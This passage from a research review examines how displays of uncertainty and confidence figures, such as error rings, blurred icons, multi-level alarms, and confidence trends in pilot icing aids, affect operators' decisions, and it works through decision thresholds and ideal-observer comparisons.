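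Some of these effects suggest uncertainty more readily than others. *Where Are You?*, a study of location displays like those in satellite navigation, describes research by MacEachren and colleagues in which people rated fuzziness and graded point size as the most intuitive. Transparency, which many tactical displays use, ranked lower. People judged how well each symbol suits the idea of uncertainty, so the ratings don't show which symbol leads to better decisions.

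### Rings, cones and the hard edge

A ring only has a definite meaning if the operator knows how often the object will be inside it. Suppose a sensor's errors follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, σ, from north to south and from east to west. The chance that the object lies within a distance r of the reported position is:

P = 1 − exp(−r² / 2σ²)

If σ is 100 metres, a ring with a radius of 118 metres contains the object half the time, and one with a radius of 245 metres contains it 95% of the time. The larger ring covers more than four times the area, though the sensor is the same. An operator who doesn't know which probability the software uses can't tell whether a large ring reflects a poor sensor or a high probability setting. When the error is larger in one direction than the other, the ring becomes an ellipse.

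Operators can also misread the line as a hard edge and assume that the object is certainly inside it and the space beyond is safe. In the example, the object is outside the smaller ring half the time, and a spot 5 metres inside that ring is only about an eighth more likely to hold the object than a spot 5 metres outside it. Routing a vehicle just outside the ring is therefore only slightly safer than routing it just inside.

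The same problem affects displays of where an object might go next. *Visualization of Uncertain Particle Movement* gives the example of a lost hiker whom someone saw walking in a certain direction at a certain speed. Uncertainty about the hiker's position, heading and speed produces a cloud of possible locations, and searchers should start where it is densest. If the three errors are independent and the error in heading is small, the approximate spread after time t is:

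along the path: √(σ_p² + (σ_v t)²)

across the path: √(σ_p² + (v t σ_h)²)

Here v is the speed, and σ_p, σ_v and σ_h are the standard deviations of position, speed and heading, with heading in radians. For a ship moving at 20 km per hour, with standard deviations of 1 km in position, 2 km per hour in speed and 10 degrees in heading, the spread after one hour is 2.2 km along the path and 3.6 km across it. After three hours, it is 6.1 km along the path and 10.5 km across it. Drawn at successive times, the areas of uncertainty form a widening cone. The calculation assumes that the ship holds its course, so a ship that turns around will soon be outside the cone.

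Designers can soften the edge of an uncertainty area by fading it outwards or by drawing two rings, one for 50% and one for 95%. They can also draw many sample paths instead of one boundary. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) cites research in which such plots helped people assess the risk from hurricanes. On a tactical map, however, 20 sample paths for each of 30 ships would clutter the display with 600 lines.

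### Does drawing the uncertainty help?

Andre and Cutler (1998), in *Displaying Uncertainty in Advanced Navigation Systems*, were among the first to test graphical displays of uncertainty. They noted that few human factors studies had examined the subject, although aircraft, cars and ships were getting advanced navigation displays. They ran two initial studies to demonstrate that showing uncertainty is useful and to find the best ways to draw different levels of it. They concluded that the value of future displays combining data from several sensors would depend on how skilfully designers presented the uncertainty in that data.

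In an experiment with US marines described by Chung and Wark, St. John and colleagues (2000) showed the enemy's likely movements either as blobs enclosing the area where the enemy should be in six hours, or as arrows showing its expected movement after two, four and six hours. Marines with either display recalled the direction and distance of the enemy's future position better than marines who had to infer it from other information. This shows that a drawn forecast is easier to remember than one the viewer has to work out, but not that the marines understood how uncertain the forecast was.

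The most detailed evidence comes from submarine officers. American submarines detect other vessels mainly by listening, which gives a vessel's direction but not its range, course or speed. Algorithms estimate these from how the direction changes over time, and their estimates often differ, especially on range.

Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2013), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, asked 15 officers, all instructors at the US Submarine School, to maneuver a simulated submarine and decide when the estimate was good enough to fire a torpedo. Seven taught skills that the task required, and eight taught other subjects, such as navigation. Each officer did one scenario with the possible solutions listed in a table and another with them drawn on the map and related plots.

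The torpedo would have hit in 80% of cases with the drawn display and 62% with the table. Almost all of the improvement came from the nonexperts, whose hit rate reached 75% with the drawn display, close to the experts' overall rate of 84%. Experts did equally well with either. Completion times did not differ significantly.

Kirschenbaum and colleagues attribute the benefit to the match between the display and the task. Judging where a vessel might be is a spatial problem, so an officer with a table has to turn the numbers into a mental picture. The officers talked aloud as they worked, and 31% of their remarks with the table were about inferring something the display did not show directly, compared with 27% with the drawn version. Chung and Wark report that animated displays of uncertainty usually work less well than static ones, but in an experiment by Mahan and colleagues on predicting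 when a ship would reach a pier, an animated display helped where spatial and numeric ones did not. The match between display and task may also explain this exception.

The submarine experiment has some weaknesses. The drawn display covered all possible solutions and graded them, while the table listed only the most likely ones, so part of the benefit may come from the extra information. The sample was small, and the reported 27 hits and 10 misses add up to 37 trials, although 15 officers with two scenarios each would produce only 30. The officers also had only one other vessel to find.

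### Blurred icons for doubtful identity

A map naturally shows where a contact is, but not how likely it is to be hostile. In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task* (2002), Finger and Bisantz tried to show that likelihood in the contact's icon. They degraded or blended pictures, such as a skull and crossbones for hostile and a dove for friendly, to represent intermediate probabilities. One series had 13 steps. In their first study, participants could sort the icons and rank them in the intended order.

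In the second study, participants watched a simulated radar screen and identified contacts as hostile or friendly. They saw degraded icons, degraded icons with a printed probability, or clear icons with a printed probability. Those who saw degraded icons without a printed probability did better than the others on some measures and equally well on the rest. Chung and Wark call it somewhat surprising that adding text to the degraded icons made identification worse, and tentatively attribute this to information overload.

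This finding is limited because the printed number repeated what the degraded icon already showed, giving participants more to read without adding information. All three displays also conveyed the probability in some form, so the experiment did not test whether showing uncertainty is better than leaving it out. The finding does not contradict the evidence that numbers convey a probability more precisely than words, because those experiments tested what people understood from a text.

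Bisantz and colleagues followed this up in 2005 with *Displaying uncertainty*, which used stock-buying decisions instead of radar contacts. Performance improved when the display expressed uncertainty more specifically, but the format, including blurred and colored icons, made little difference. In a further experiment, participants indicated which probabilities each symbol could stand for, and their answers were very similar across people and formats. People can therefore use a blurred icon much as they use a number, at least when they have learned the scale and have time to look.

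Cha and colleagues cite Bisantz's conclusion that people sort uncertainty into a few categories, whether the display uses words or graphics. They also repeat a standard design rule to prefer distinct color changes to gradual ones. An icon that fades smoothly from 100% to 50% may therefore convey little more than one with three or four distinct steps.

Riveiro and colleagues (2014) compared displays with and without uncertainty in an air defence simulation. The 22 experienced air traffic operators had to identify and prioritize threats among 119 targets in limited time. One group saw semi-transparent circles that showed how uncertain each position was, and lines whose thickness showed the accuracy of values such as altitude and range. According to Chung and Wark's summary, this group needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification and identified more hostile and suspect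 targets. The summary gives no false alarm rate, so some of the increase could reflect a greater readiness to call targets hostile.

### Labels, hovering and bars above the target

Hiding details until the operator points at a symbol keeps the map clear. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) tested whether it also leaves users knowing less about the situation. The study used the Tactical Awareness Kit, a map display for military teams, and simulated software that recognizes targets and estimates how likely each identification is to be right. One design printed this information in a label, while the other showed a dot that users had to hover over to read it. The researchers paused the simulated battle at decision points to assess what users knew.

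Users had the best awareness with the label, which showed all the relevant probabilities, but the study had few users and compared only two designs. The result fits the earlier finding by Wintle and colleagues that only about half of readers used a definition that appeared on mouse-over. Text hurt in the radar experiment, but the label may have helped here because it supplied information that users would otherwise have had to look for. If a probability should affect the decision, it is safer to keep it visible and leave the hover box for background, such as which sensor made the report.

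Gardony and colleagues tested graphics displayed above a target. In virtual reality, 36 US soldiers, 29 of whom were included in the analysis, watched a figure walk towards them and judged from its camouflage whether it was friendly or enemy. A box around the figure imitated a target-recognition aid. In some blocks of trials, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box also showed the aid's estimate on a scale from certainly friendly to certainly enemy. The estimate changed up to ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

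There was little evidence that either graphic changed the overall error rate, but both changed the pattern of errors. When a distant figure wore an unmixed camouflage pattern, soldiers who had only the box were cautious about answering "enemy", and about 18% of those answers were wrong. With the dots, about 33% were wrong, although the margins of error overlap. Gardony and colleagues interpret the loss of caution as greater trust in the aid when the target was hard to see. Mistaking a friend for an enemy is a serious error for a soldier deciding whether to shoot, so results can be worse even when the overall error rate is unchanged.

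### Uncertainty across a whole area

Sometimes the uncertainty is in the map rather than the objects on it. For example, an underwater vehicle may have measured the depth of the seabed in only some places. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that estimates values between measurements and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. Software can draw this uncertainty as contour lines.

*Perceiving uncertainty* (2026) used such maps in an exploratory experiment. Its 18 participants completed 108 trials, drawing paths for an underwater vehicle that avoided dangers. The experiment varied the contours and the variance setting of the Gaussian process, and measured how often people redrew their paths. Contours lowered the redraw rate, with a modest U-shaped relationship, so changing them further seems to stop helping beyond some point. The variance setting had an inverted U-shaped effect, and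 the study reports that moderate values reduced ambiguity and improved performance.

The redraw rate is hard to interpret because people may redraw a path when they are confused or when the map has helped them find a better one. An AI agent with a more or less realistic face also cast doubt on participants' performance, and its appearance affected their trust. The results support testing several contour settings before choosing one, but they don't show which setting would suit other maps.

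### Clutter

Every ring, label and contour takes some of the operator's attention away from the symbols. In a pilot study that Aleva and Schaffner describe, people began to lose information when military symbols showed more than four or five kinds at once. A symbol that already shows an object's type, allegiance, course and speed may have room for one kind of uncertainty, but probably not for position, identity, age and source together. *Reducing Cognitive Load Using Adaptive Uncertainty Visualization* (Block, 2013) describes the same trade-off in combat, where showing the causes of uncertainty informs operators but takes up their limited attention.

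Most experiments understate the problem because they use simple scenes. Kirschenbaum and colleagues warn that in crowded coastal waters, the areas of uncertainty around several vessels could overlap or add to an already cluttered screen. Where three ellipses overlap, an operator would have to work out which vessels might be there. Large ellipses would also draw the eye more than small ones, even though they mark less certain positions.

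Showing uncertainty on a map doesn't have to clutter it. Chung and Wark describe an experiment by Leitner and Buttenfield in which people used a map to choose sites for a conservation area and an airport. Showing uncertainty through texture or lightness did not noticeably slow their decisions. It improved their choices for the conservation area, which was the easier task, but not for the airport.

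Designers can limit clutter by showing an ellipse only when the uncertainty could change the operator's decision. If a ship is 50 km from a restricted zone, a position error of 1 km hardly matters, but if the ship is 2 km away, the operator needs to see the uncertainty. The rule has to be visible to operators, or they could take a symbol without an ellipse for an exact position. Designers can also convey uncertainty through sound or touch, for example by raising the pitch of a tone as uncertainty increases. Chung and Wark point out that sound used this way only describes the spot the operator has selected, while a visual display gives an overview.

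### Preferred formats and effective ones

Asking users which display they like best can lead designers to choose a worse one. Chung and Wark review research that found color saturation, the vividness of a color, to be a poor way to show uncertainty. Transparency worked better, but users in one of the studies still preferred saturation.

Preferences also differ between jobs. When Slocum and colleagues developed a tool for displaying forecasts of the world's water balance, officials who made decisions preferred color, while engineers and scientists preferred separate symbols. The researchers suggested that color gave the officials a better overview and symbols suited detailed analysis. The test recorded these preferences but did not measure how well either group made decisions.

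The submarine research shows a similar gap. In a pilot study, five very experienced officers spent 66% of their time looking at spatial displays and 27% looking at tables or text, though with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. But in the main experiment, experts did no better with the drawn display than with the table. The nonexperts needed the drawn display, so a designer who looked only at the experts' results could have concluded that the format did not matter.

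## When a confidence figure can improve a decision

A confidence figure doesn't help an operator, even one who understands it perfectly, if the best action is the same whatever the figure is. Whether it helps depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be and what else the operator can find out before acting.

### The acceptance threshold

Suppose an agent's advice has a probability p of being right. Accepting wrong advice costs a, rejecting right advice costs r, and correct decisions cost nothing. An operator who accepts pays a whenever the advice is wrong, which averages (1 − p)a per decision. An operator who rejects pays r whenever the advice is right, which averages pr. Accepting is therefore cheaper when (1 − p)a is less than pr, which rearranges to:

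p > a / (a + r)

Accepting an agent's advice is the better choice when the probability that the advice is right exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 50% if accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, and 80% if it is four times as bad. A confidence label can change the best choice only if this probability is above the threshold for some labels and below it for others.

The table shows two invented cases with two plans, equal costs and two equally frequent labels.

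| What the labels mean | Best policy without labels | Right choices | Best policy with labels | Right choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | Accept everything | 75% | Accept everything | 75% |
| 90% and 30% | Accept everything | 60% | Accept at 90%, reject at 30% | 80% |

As with the Recommender, the labels never change the best choice if high-confidence recommendations are right 90% of the time and low-confidence ones 60%. If low-confidence recommendations are right only 30% of the time, 15 of every 50 are right, and choosing Plan B in all 50 cases gives 35 right choices instead. With the 45 right choices from the high-confidence cases, the total is 80 in 100.

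The 90% and 60% labels can be useful when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose accepting wrong advice causes a loss of 4 and rejecting right advice causes a loss of 1. The operator should then accept advice only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. Without labels, the operator should reject everything, for an average loss of 0.75. With labels, the operator should accept advice labelled 90% and reject advice labelled 60%, which lowers the average loss to 0.5.

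The threshold also applies only when rejecting wrong advice leads to the right answer, as it does when there are only two plans. A classifier with ten classes may assign only 30% confidence to "truck", but "truck" is still the best guess if every other class scores lower.

### The value of checking

Many operators can also check a recommendation before deciding. Suppose that either mistake loses 10 points, and that a check loses 2 points but always reveals the better plan. Accepting the recommendation without checking loses an average of 1 point at 90% confidence and 4 points at 60%, so checking is better at 60% but not at 90%.

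| Policy with the 90% and 60% labels | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | 2.5 |
| Check everything | 2 |
| Check only the 60% cases | 1.5 |

Without labels, the operator can do no better than check everything, so the labels save 0.5 per decision.

This saving depends on the cost and quality of the check. If a check costs less than 1, the operator should check every plan, and if it costs more than 4, the operator should check none. The labels make no difference in either case. If a check costs 2 but catches only half of the bad plans, then checking a plan at 60% confidence costs 4 on average, 2 for the check and 2 for the errors it misses. This is no better than accepting the plan unchecked.

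A confidence display can help by changing the operator's choice or by guiding what they check. The second requires a check that is practical for the operator to run and accurate enough to act on. An operator who sees only a coding agent's closing summary has no such check.

### Alarms with more than two levels

Alarm researchers have tested both of these uses. A conventional alarm is either on or off. Designers usually set it to go off on weak evidence so that it misses few real problems, but this produces many false alarms. Operators then start to ignore it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

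In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm, which uses several levels to show how likely an event is to be real. Participants used a four-level version while also doing a tracking task. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports that the extra levels did not improve tracking but did improve responses to the alarm when tracking was hard. The experiment had only four participants, so the result is a first indication at best.

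In a larger test by Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), 60 people operated a simulated chemical plant. They did sums to order chemicals while an automatic system inspected containers of the finished product. After each alert, they decided whether to repair the container. They lost 2 points for repairing a good container or leaving a faulty one, so the acceptance threshold was 50%. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, summarize how often the alerts were right and how people who could not check them responded.

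| Alert | Alerts per 100 containers | Container really faulty | Best response | Participants repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level system: alarm | 68 | 43% | Ignore | about 70% |
| Three-level system: alarm | 16 | 88% | Repair | 99% |
| Three-level system: warning | 52 | 29% | Ignore | 31% |

In the three-level system, alarms and warnings fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the best response differs between them. The best policy with two levels is to ignore every alert, which leaves 29 faulty containers unrepaired. With three levels, repairing after alarms and ignoring warnings gives 17 errors. At the rates in the table, participants would do worse, making about 36 errors with two levels and 24 with three. The extra level helped, but people still responded to many warnings they should have ignored.

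This benefit depends on the penalties. If the penalty for leaving a faulty container were three times the penalty for an unnecessary repair, repairing would be the better choice whenever the chance of a fault was above 25%. The best policy would then be to repair after every alert, so distinguishing alarms from warnings would not change any decision. In real plants, a missed fault is often far worse than a false alarm.

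Other participants in the 2014 experiment could open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. People with two levels checked 92% of alerts, while those with three checked 92% of warnings but only 37% of alarms. Both groups made equally few errors, but people with three levels completed more orders in the other task. The extra level saved time by helping people choose which alerts to check. A study that measured only the accuracy of responses to alerts would have missed this benefit.

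Wiczorek and colleagues then compared two, three and four levels with 44 students. The four-level system split the warnings into amber ones, which were right half the time, and yellow ones, which were right 18% of the time. Errors fell with each added level because participants made fewer unnecessary repairs. Even perfect use of the three-level or four-level system would give 17 errors, so the fourth level could not improve the best possible score. It seems to have made a good policy easier to follow, since participants repaired after only 1 of 34 yellow warnings. Neither the three-level nor the four-level system significantly reduced the number of missed faults or freed time for the other task.

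Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that people had reduced the four levels to two, treating yellow as safe and amber as an alarm. The laboratory later tested this with a two-level alarm that went off only from the amber threshold up, which made 69% of its alarms correct. Participants obeyed it consistently and missed fewer faults than people using any of the other systems, even though the alarm itself missed more faults than those systems did. Extra levels may therefore help partly by compensating for an alarm that goes off too easily.

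Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from a third alert level. In two experiments, each with 12 student pilots, participants kept a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. The third level was an amber warning for borderline cases. In the first experiment, tracking error was about 7% higher with three levels than with two. In the second, the extra level made pilots less accurate at spotting conflicts when tracking was hard.

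### Comparing people with an ideal observer

Participants who couldn't check the containers had only the alert to go on. Most operators also have their own evidence, such as the map or the image. For them, a confidence figure can also change the choice by showing how strong contrary evidence must be to outweigh the advice.

Suppose an operator's own judgment is right 80% of the time, independently of the agent's, and all errors are equally serious. The agent is right 75% of the time overall, so without confidence labels the operator should go with their own judgment whenever the two disagree, and will be right 80% of the time. Now suppose labels accurately show whether each piece of the agent's advice has a 90% or 60% chance of being right. The operator should then follow the agent at 90% and their own judgment at 60%, which raises accuracy to 85%. Neither label would justify rejecting the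 advice if the operator had nothing else to go on.

An ideal observer is a mathematical model of a decision maker who uses all available information as well as possible. Researchers compare its calculated score on a task with people's scores to measure how much useful information people fail to use. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) makes this comparison for people working with a decision aid.

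When the aid gives only an answer, the ideal operator demands less evidence for that answer and more for the alternative. In signal detection terms, the operator moves their cut-off. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to later research, gives the best position when the costs are equal:

c* = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

Here p is the probability of a signal given the aid's answer, d′ is the operator's own sensitivity, and a cut-off of zero is neutral. If the aid reports a signal and is right 93% of the time, an operator with a d′ of 2 should move the cut-off to −1.29, which strongly favours agreeing with the aid. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, the best cut-off is −0.20, close to neutral.

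When the aid also reports how strong its evidence is, the ideal operator averages that evidence with their own, giving more weight to the more sensitive of the two. If the operator and the aid make independent errors, the best possible sensitivity is:

d′ together = √(d′ operator² + d′ aid²)

An operator with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3 can reach 3.6 together. With a neutral bias, the operator alone would be right 84% of the time, the aid alone 93% and the two together 96%. The combined figures are too high if the operator and the aid tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because they rely on the same blurred image.

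### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley asked participants whether images of random colored dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant color. Before each image, an aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer. In the first and third experiments, the answer included a strength rating, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, participants saw only the color. Each experiment's analysis covered 36 people.

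The aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments with ratings and by 0.55 in the one without. Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. Copying the aid every time would have made them right 93% of the time.

The table compares participants' sensitivity in all three experiments with what they would have achieved under different strategies.

| Strategy | Difference in d′ from participants' results |
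|---|---|
| Ideal weighting of the aid's evidence and one's own | +1.00 |
| Equal weighting of the aid's evidence and one's own | +0.92 |
| Ideal cut-off after each answer, ignoring ratings | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either the aid or the person favors it | +0.46 |
| Leave every decision to whichever is more accurate | +0.29 |
| Follow the aid on a random 93% of trials | +0.11 |
| Toss a coin when the two disagree | −0.27 |

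A model in which people follow the aid on a random 93% of trials came closest to participants' sensitivity, but it predicted far more agreement with the aid than they showed. Bartlett and McCarley think it more likely that people moved their cut-offs in the right direction but not far enough. Depending on the aid's answer, the estimated cut-offs were −0.54 and +0.60, while the ideal ones were −1.19 and +1.19. Another model, in which each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, fitted the data about equally well, but it required that share to range from almost none to almost all across people. Bartlett and McCarley find this less plausible.

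The potential benefit of the ratings was also smaller than the 1.00 gap suggests. They raise the ideal d′ by only about 0.3 (the difference between the first and third rows), which adds one or two percentage points of accuracy. Most of the shortfall arose because people gave the aid's answer too little weight. The comparison of the first two experiments doesn't rule out a small benefit, since its margin of error runs from 0.27 in favor of ratings to 0.41 against them.

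Participants knew only that higher ratings were more likely to be right. They did not know that, under the model that generated the ratings, "Orange 2.14" meant the image was almost certainly orange, while a rating of 0.3 meant a probability of only about 71%. To test whether the rating format was to blame, Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tried other formats, including likelihood ratios, confidence ratings and verbal expressions of confidence, some with a graphic. Performance was similar in every format and still well below the ideal, so a clearer number or word was not enough to correct this.

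*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* found the same general shortfall when people searched simulated baggage images for a target instead of judging dots. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley varied the aid's reliability. Aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's discrimination, but one that was right 60% of the time did not. Even an ideal observer would have gained little from that aid, which could raise a d′ of 2 to only about 2.06.

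### Why the results differ

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggests that a second task explains why graded information helped with alarms but not with dots. People with less time to verify advice may depend more on its stated confidence. This explanation fits the chemical plant experiments, but it can't be complete, because Wickens and Colcombe's pilots also had a second task and did not benefit.

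The acceptance threshold is another reason. In the chemical plant, alarms and warnings called for opposite responses. The dot aid always named the color it estimated to be more likely, so its answer was at least 50% likely to be right even when its confidence rating was low. A low rating could help only people who combined it with their own impression of the image. The same paper makes a related point about an experiment with pilots, in which low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time and rejecting it helped.

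The threshold may also help explain Wickens and Colcombe's result. About half of their amber warnings were for real conflicts, so an amber warning gave pilots no reason to prefer either response. It prompted them to check the traffic display, but these were also the cases they could judge least accurately. An aircraft passing at 3 miles counted as a conflict and one passing at 4 miles did not.

Another possibility, which Bartlett and McCarley suggest, is that people ignored the ratings to avoid the effort of reading and remembering a number on every trial. They doubt that the problem was working out the right weights, because equal weights would have lowered d′ by only about 0.08. People could also have used a simple rule, such as following the aid when its rating was high and their own judgment when it was low. A red or yellow light takes less effort to use than "2.14", particularly when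 each color corresponds to an action.

Practice differed as well. The chemical plant participants had a long practice block with feedback on their errors, and in the comparison of two, three and four levels they also learned how often each alert was right. The dot participants practiced with feedback too, but in the 2017 experiments nobody told them how often the aid was right at each rating. The experiments differ in so many ways that they can't show which difference matters most. A more direct test would keep the task and display the same and change only how often low-confidence advice is right, from 60% to 30%, and whether participants have a second task.

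## Experiments with pilots

Ice can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, in either the wings or the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the tail). The two cases call for nearly opposite responses. The pilot lowers the nose after a wing stall, but pulls back on the controls and retracts the flaps after a tailplane stall. The wrong response makes the stall worse.

Pilots often have little evidence about where ice has formed on the aircraft. In a survey described in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said that they detect ice mainly by looking for it. They can't always see the tailplane, and in their worst encounters the problems began suddenly. The same project was developing a decision aid that uses a neural network to estimate how ice is affecting the aircraft from the way it flies. Nadine Sarter, a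 human factors researcher on the project, and her colleagues used a flight simulator to test how such an aid should present its conclusions.

### Reporting the ice or recommending a response

In the first of these experiments, by Sarter and Schroeder, 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches involved ice on the wings, eight involved ice on the tailplane and four had no ice. One group had a status display, which showed where the ice was. Another had a command display, which recommended a response, and a third had no aid. Both displays were right 70% of the time.

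Pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time. Pilots with an aid stalled 18% of the time when its information was right and 89% of the time when it was wrong. Bragg and colleagues don't give separate rates for the two displays, but they report that with either display, pilots did better than unaided pilots when the information was right and worse when it was wrong.

The harm from wrong information was much larger than the benefit from right information. If these rates held for every approach with ice, pilots using an aid that was right 70% of the time would stall on 39% of those approaches, more than with no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time for pilots to stall no more often than without it. The required accuracy could be higher still, because pilots might check a more reliable aid less carefully.

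When the information was wrong, pilots made fewer errors with the status display than with the command display. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tailplane still has to choose a response, and while choosing can compare the report with other evidence, such as the feel of the controls or a loss of airspeed. An instruction to pull back spares the pilot that choice but doesn't show the diagnosis. If something feels wrong, the pilot has to infer the diagnosis before judging whether it was mistaken.

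Bragg and colleagues suggest command displays for urgent problems, where acting at once matters more than avoiding an occasional wrong action. They prefer status displays when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. A stall close to the ground is both urgent and severe, so their advice doesn't determine which display to use.

### Adding a confidence trend

Neither display helped pilots tell which information was likely to be wrong. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether showing a decision aid's confidence case by case would help. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw continually updated information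 about its confidence.

*Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) gives further details of this experiment. The overall reliability was again 70%. The confidence display was a line graph covering the current approach and the previous four, so pilots could see whether the aid's confidence was rising or falling.

Pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. According to Price, the group without the display made about twice as many errors on the main task. They were also more likely to follow the aid when they shouldn't have, especially when their workload was high.

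The reversals suggest that the display may have helped pilots decide how soon to abandon the aid's advice when the aircraft didn't recover. At that point, the response may need more time, or it may be the wrong one. A pilot who knows only that the aid is right 70% of the time has a reason to persist, but seeing low confidence gives the pilot a reason to try the opposite.

Pilots can also overreact to low confidence. If following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally serious mistakes, a pilot should do the opposite of low-confidence advice from the start only when it has less than a 50% chance of being right. Even then, the pilot will reject some correct advice. If the aircraft is high enough to allow a second attempt, the pilot could correct some of those errors by starting with the likelier response and reversing it if the aircraft doesn't recover.

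The experiment had no group without an aid, so it doesn't show whether a 70% reliable aid with a confidence display is safer than no aid. This gap matters because of Sarter and Schroeder's stall rates. The display also combined current confidence with its recent history, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

It isn't clear how much attention the display took, either. Pilots also had to watch for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and everyone in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display added no burden. Price objects that the test can't detect a difference in attention between the groups when both miss every failure.

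### When two weather displays disagree

Pilots can also infer uncertainty from disagreement between two instruments, even if neither displays a confidence figure. Bliss, Fallon and colleagues (2005), in *Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather*, studied this with pairs of airline pilots. Each crew flew a simulated trip from New York to Miami and back, and encountered six weather events. One display showed the aircraft's onboard radar. The other showed images that aircraft can receive by datalink from NEXRAD, a network of ground-based weather radars. The weather appeared sometimes on both displays and sometimes on only one.

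Crews saw the displays at 160, 80, 40 and 20 nautical miles from each event and decided each time whether they would change course. They had to keep flying the planned route whatever they decided. Two airline captains supplied the answers that were counted as correct. The 12 crews in the analysis made 288 decisions, of which 59% were correct.

Crews trusted the onboard radar more than NEXRAD. Their average confidence that the weather was real was 92 out of 100 when both displays showed it and 68 when only NEXRAD did. The table compares how confident crews were in their decisions with how accurate those decisions were. The odds of a correct decision are adjusted for other factors, such as distance to the weather.

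| Weather appeared on | Confidence in the decision | Odds of a correct decision, relative to both displays |
|---|---|---|
| Both displays | 93 | 1 |
| Onboard radar only | 90 | about 0.5 |
| NEXRAD only | 87 | about 4 |

Crews were least confident in the condition where they were most often correct. They were much less likely to change course when only NEXRAD showed the weather, so if staying on course was usually correct for those events, they may have been right because they discounted NEXRAD. Agreement between the displays made crews more confident, but that confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

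These odds come from few situations, since each row of the table covers only two weather events. A crew's four decisions about the same event also depended on one another. As Bliss and colleagues point out, a crew that chose wrongly at 160 miles was likely to stay wrong as it got closer.

The crews also tended to favour whichever display showed danger. They chose to change course in 189 of the 288 decisions, and as they approached an event they lost trust in a display that didn't show it. When the weather is harmless, this caution wastes time and fuel on detours.

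*An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts*, a later survey of 108 airline, corporate and private pilots, found a similar pattern. Conflicts over weather were the most common, typically between a certified panel instrument and an uncertified app. Most pilots trusted the certified instrument and acted on it. Their reasons included its accuracy, their training, a requirement to use it, and the fact that it indicated the greater hazard. A pilot who follows the certified instrument for that last reason might not follow it when it shows clear skies and the app shows a storm.

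Pilots can't tell how likely either display is to be right just from the fact that the two disagree. One may be out of date. Parmar (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)*, explains that NEXRAD images can be about 14 minutes old before the next one replaces them, although pilots tend to treat them as current. In that time, a storm moving at 30 knots would travel 7 nautical miles, about a third of the minimum distance from hazardous weather that the US aviation regulator recommends (20 nautical miles).

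Parmar tested a display that showed a NEXRAD image alongside the probability that a route would pass within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes. One group saw only the image. The others also saw probabilities, which were as accurate as current forecasts, as accurate as forecasts are likely to get in the near future, or at a level of accuracy that would require major advances in forecasting.

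People made better decisions with the probabilities than with the image alone, and the benefit grew as the probabilities became more accurate. Their confidence in their own decisions also became better calibrated. The aid's only output was the probability, so the gain came from having the aid, not only from seeing its confidence. McGuirl and Sarter tested the effect of showing confidence more directly, because both of their groups had the same aid.

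### Probabilities in a NASA diversion planner

Showing pilots a probability can also change how much they check. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested a NASA planner that recommends where an aircraft should land when it can't reach its destination. Twelve airline pilots acted as a ground operator who had to divert several aircraft under time pressure. Each pilot handled six scenarios of six aircraft each.

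The experiment had three display conditions, and two of them showed a probability:

- Baseline gave the recommended airport and runway, the runway's length, the type of approach and the distance, with no probability.
- Value added the probability of landing successfully on the first attempt.
- Logic showed the same probability and added the reasons behind it, such as the weather on the way.

Failure meant breaking off the approach and going around, not crashing. For the half of the aircraft that the researchers called low risk, the best available option had at least an 80% chance of success. For the high-risk half, the best option had a 40% to 65% chance.

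| What pilots did | Aircraft | Baseline | Value and Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the weather report or approach chart | Low risk | about 62% | 28–34% |
| Checked the weather report or approach chart | High risk | 65% | 41–44% |
| Looked at other airports | Low risk | 74% | 37–38% |
| Looked at other airports | High risk | 73% | 76–78% |

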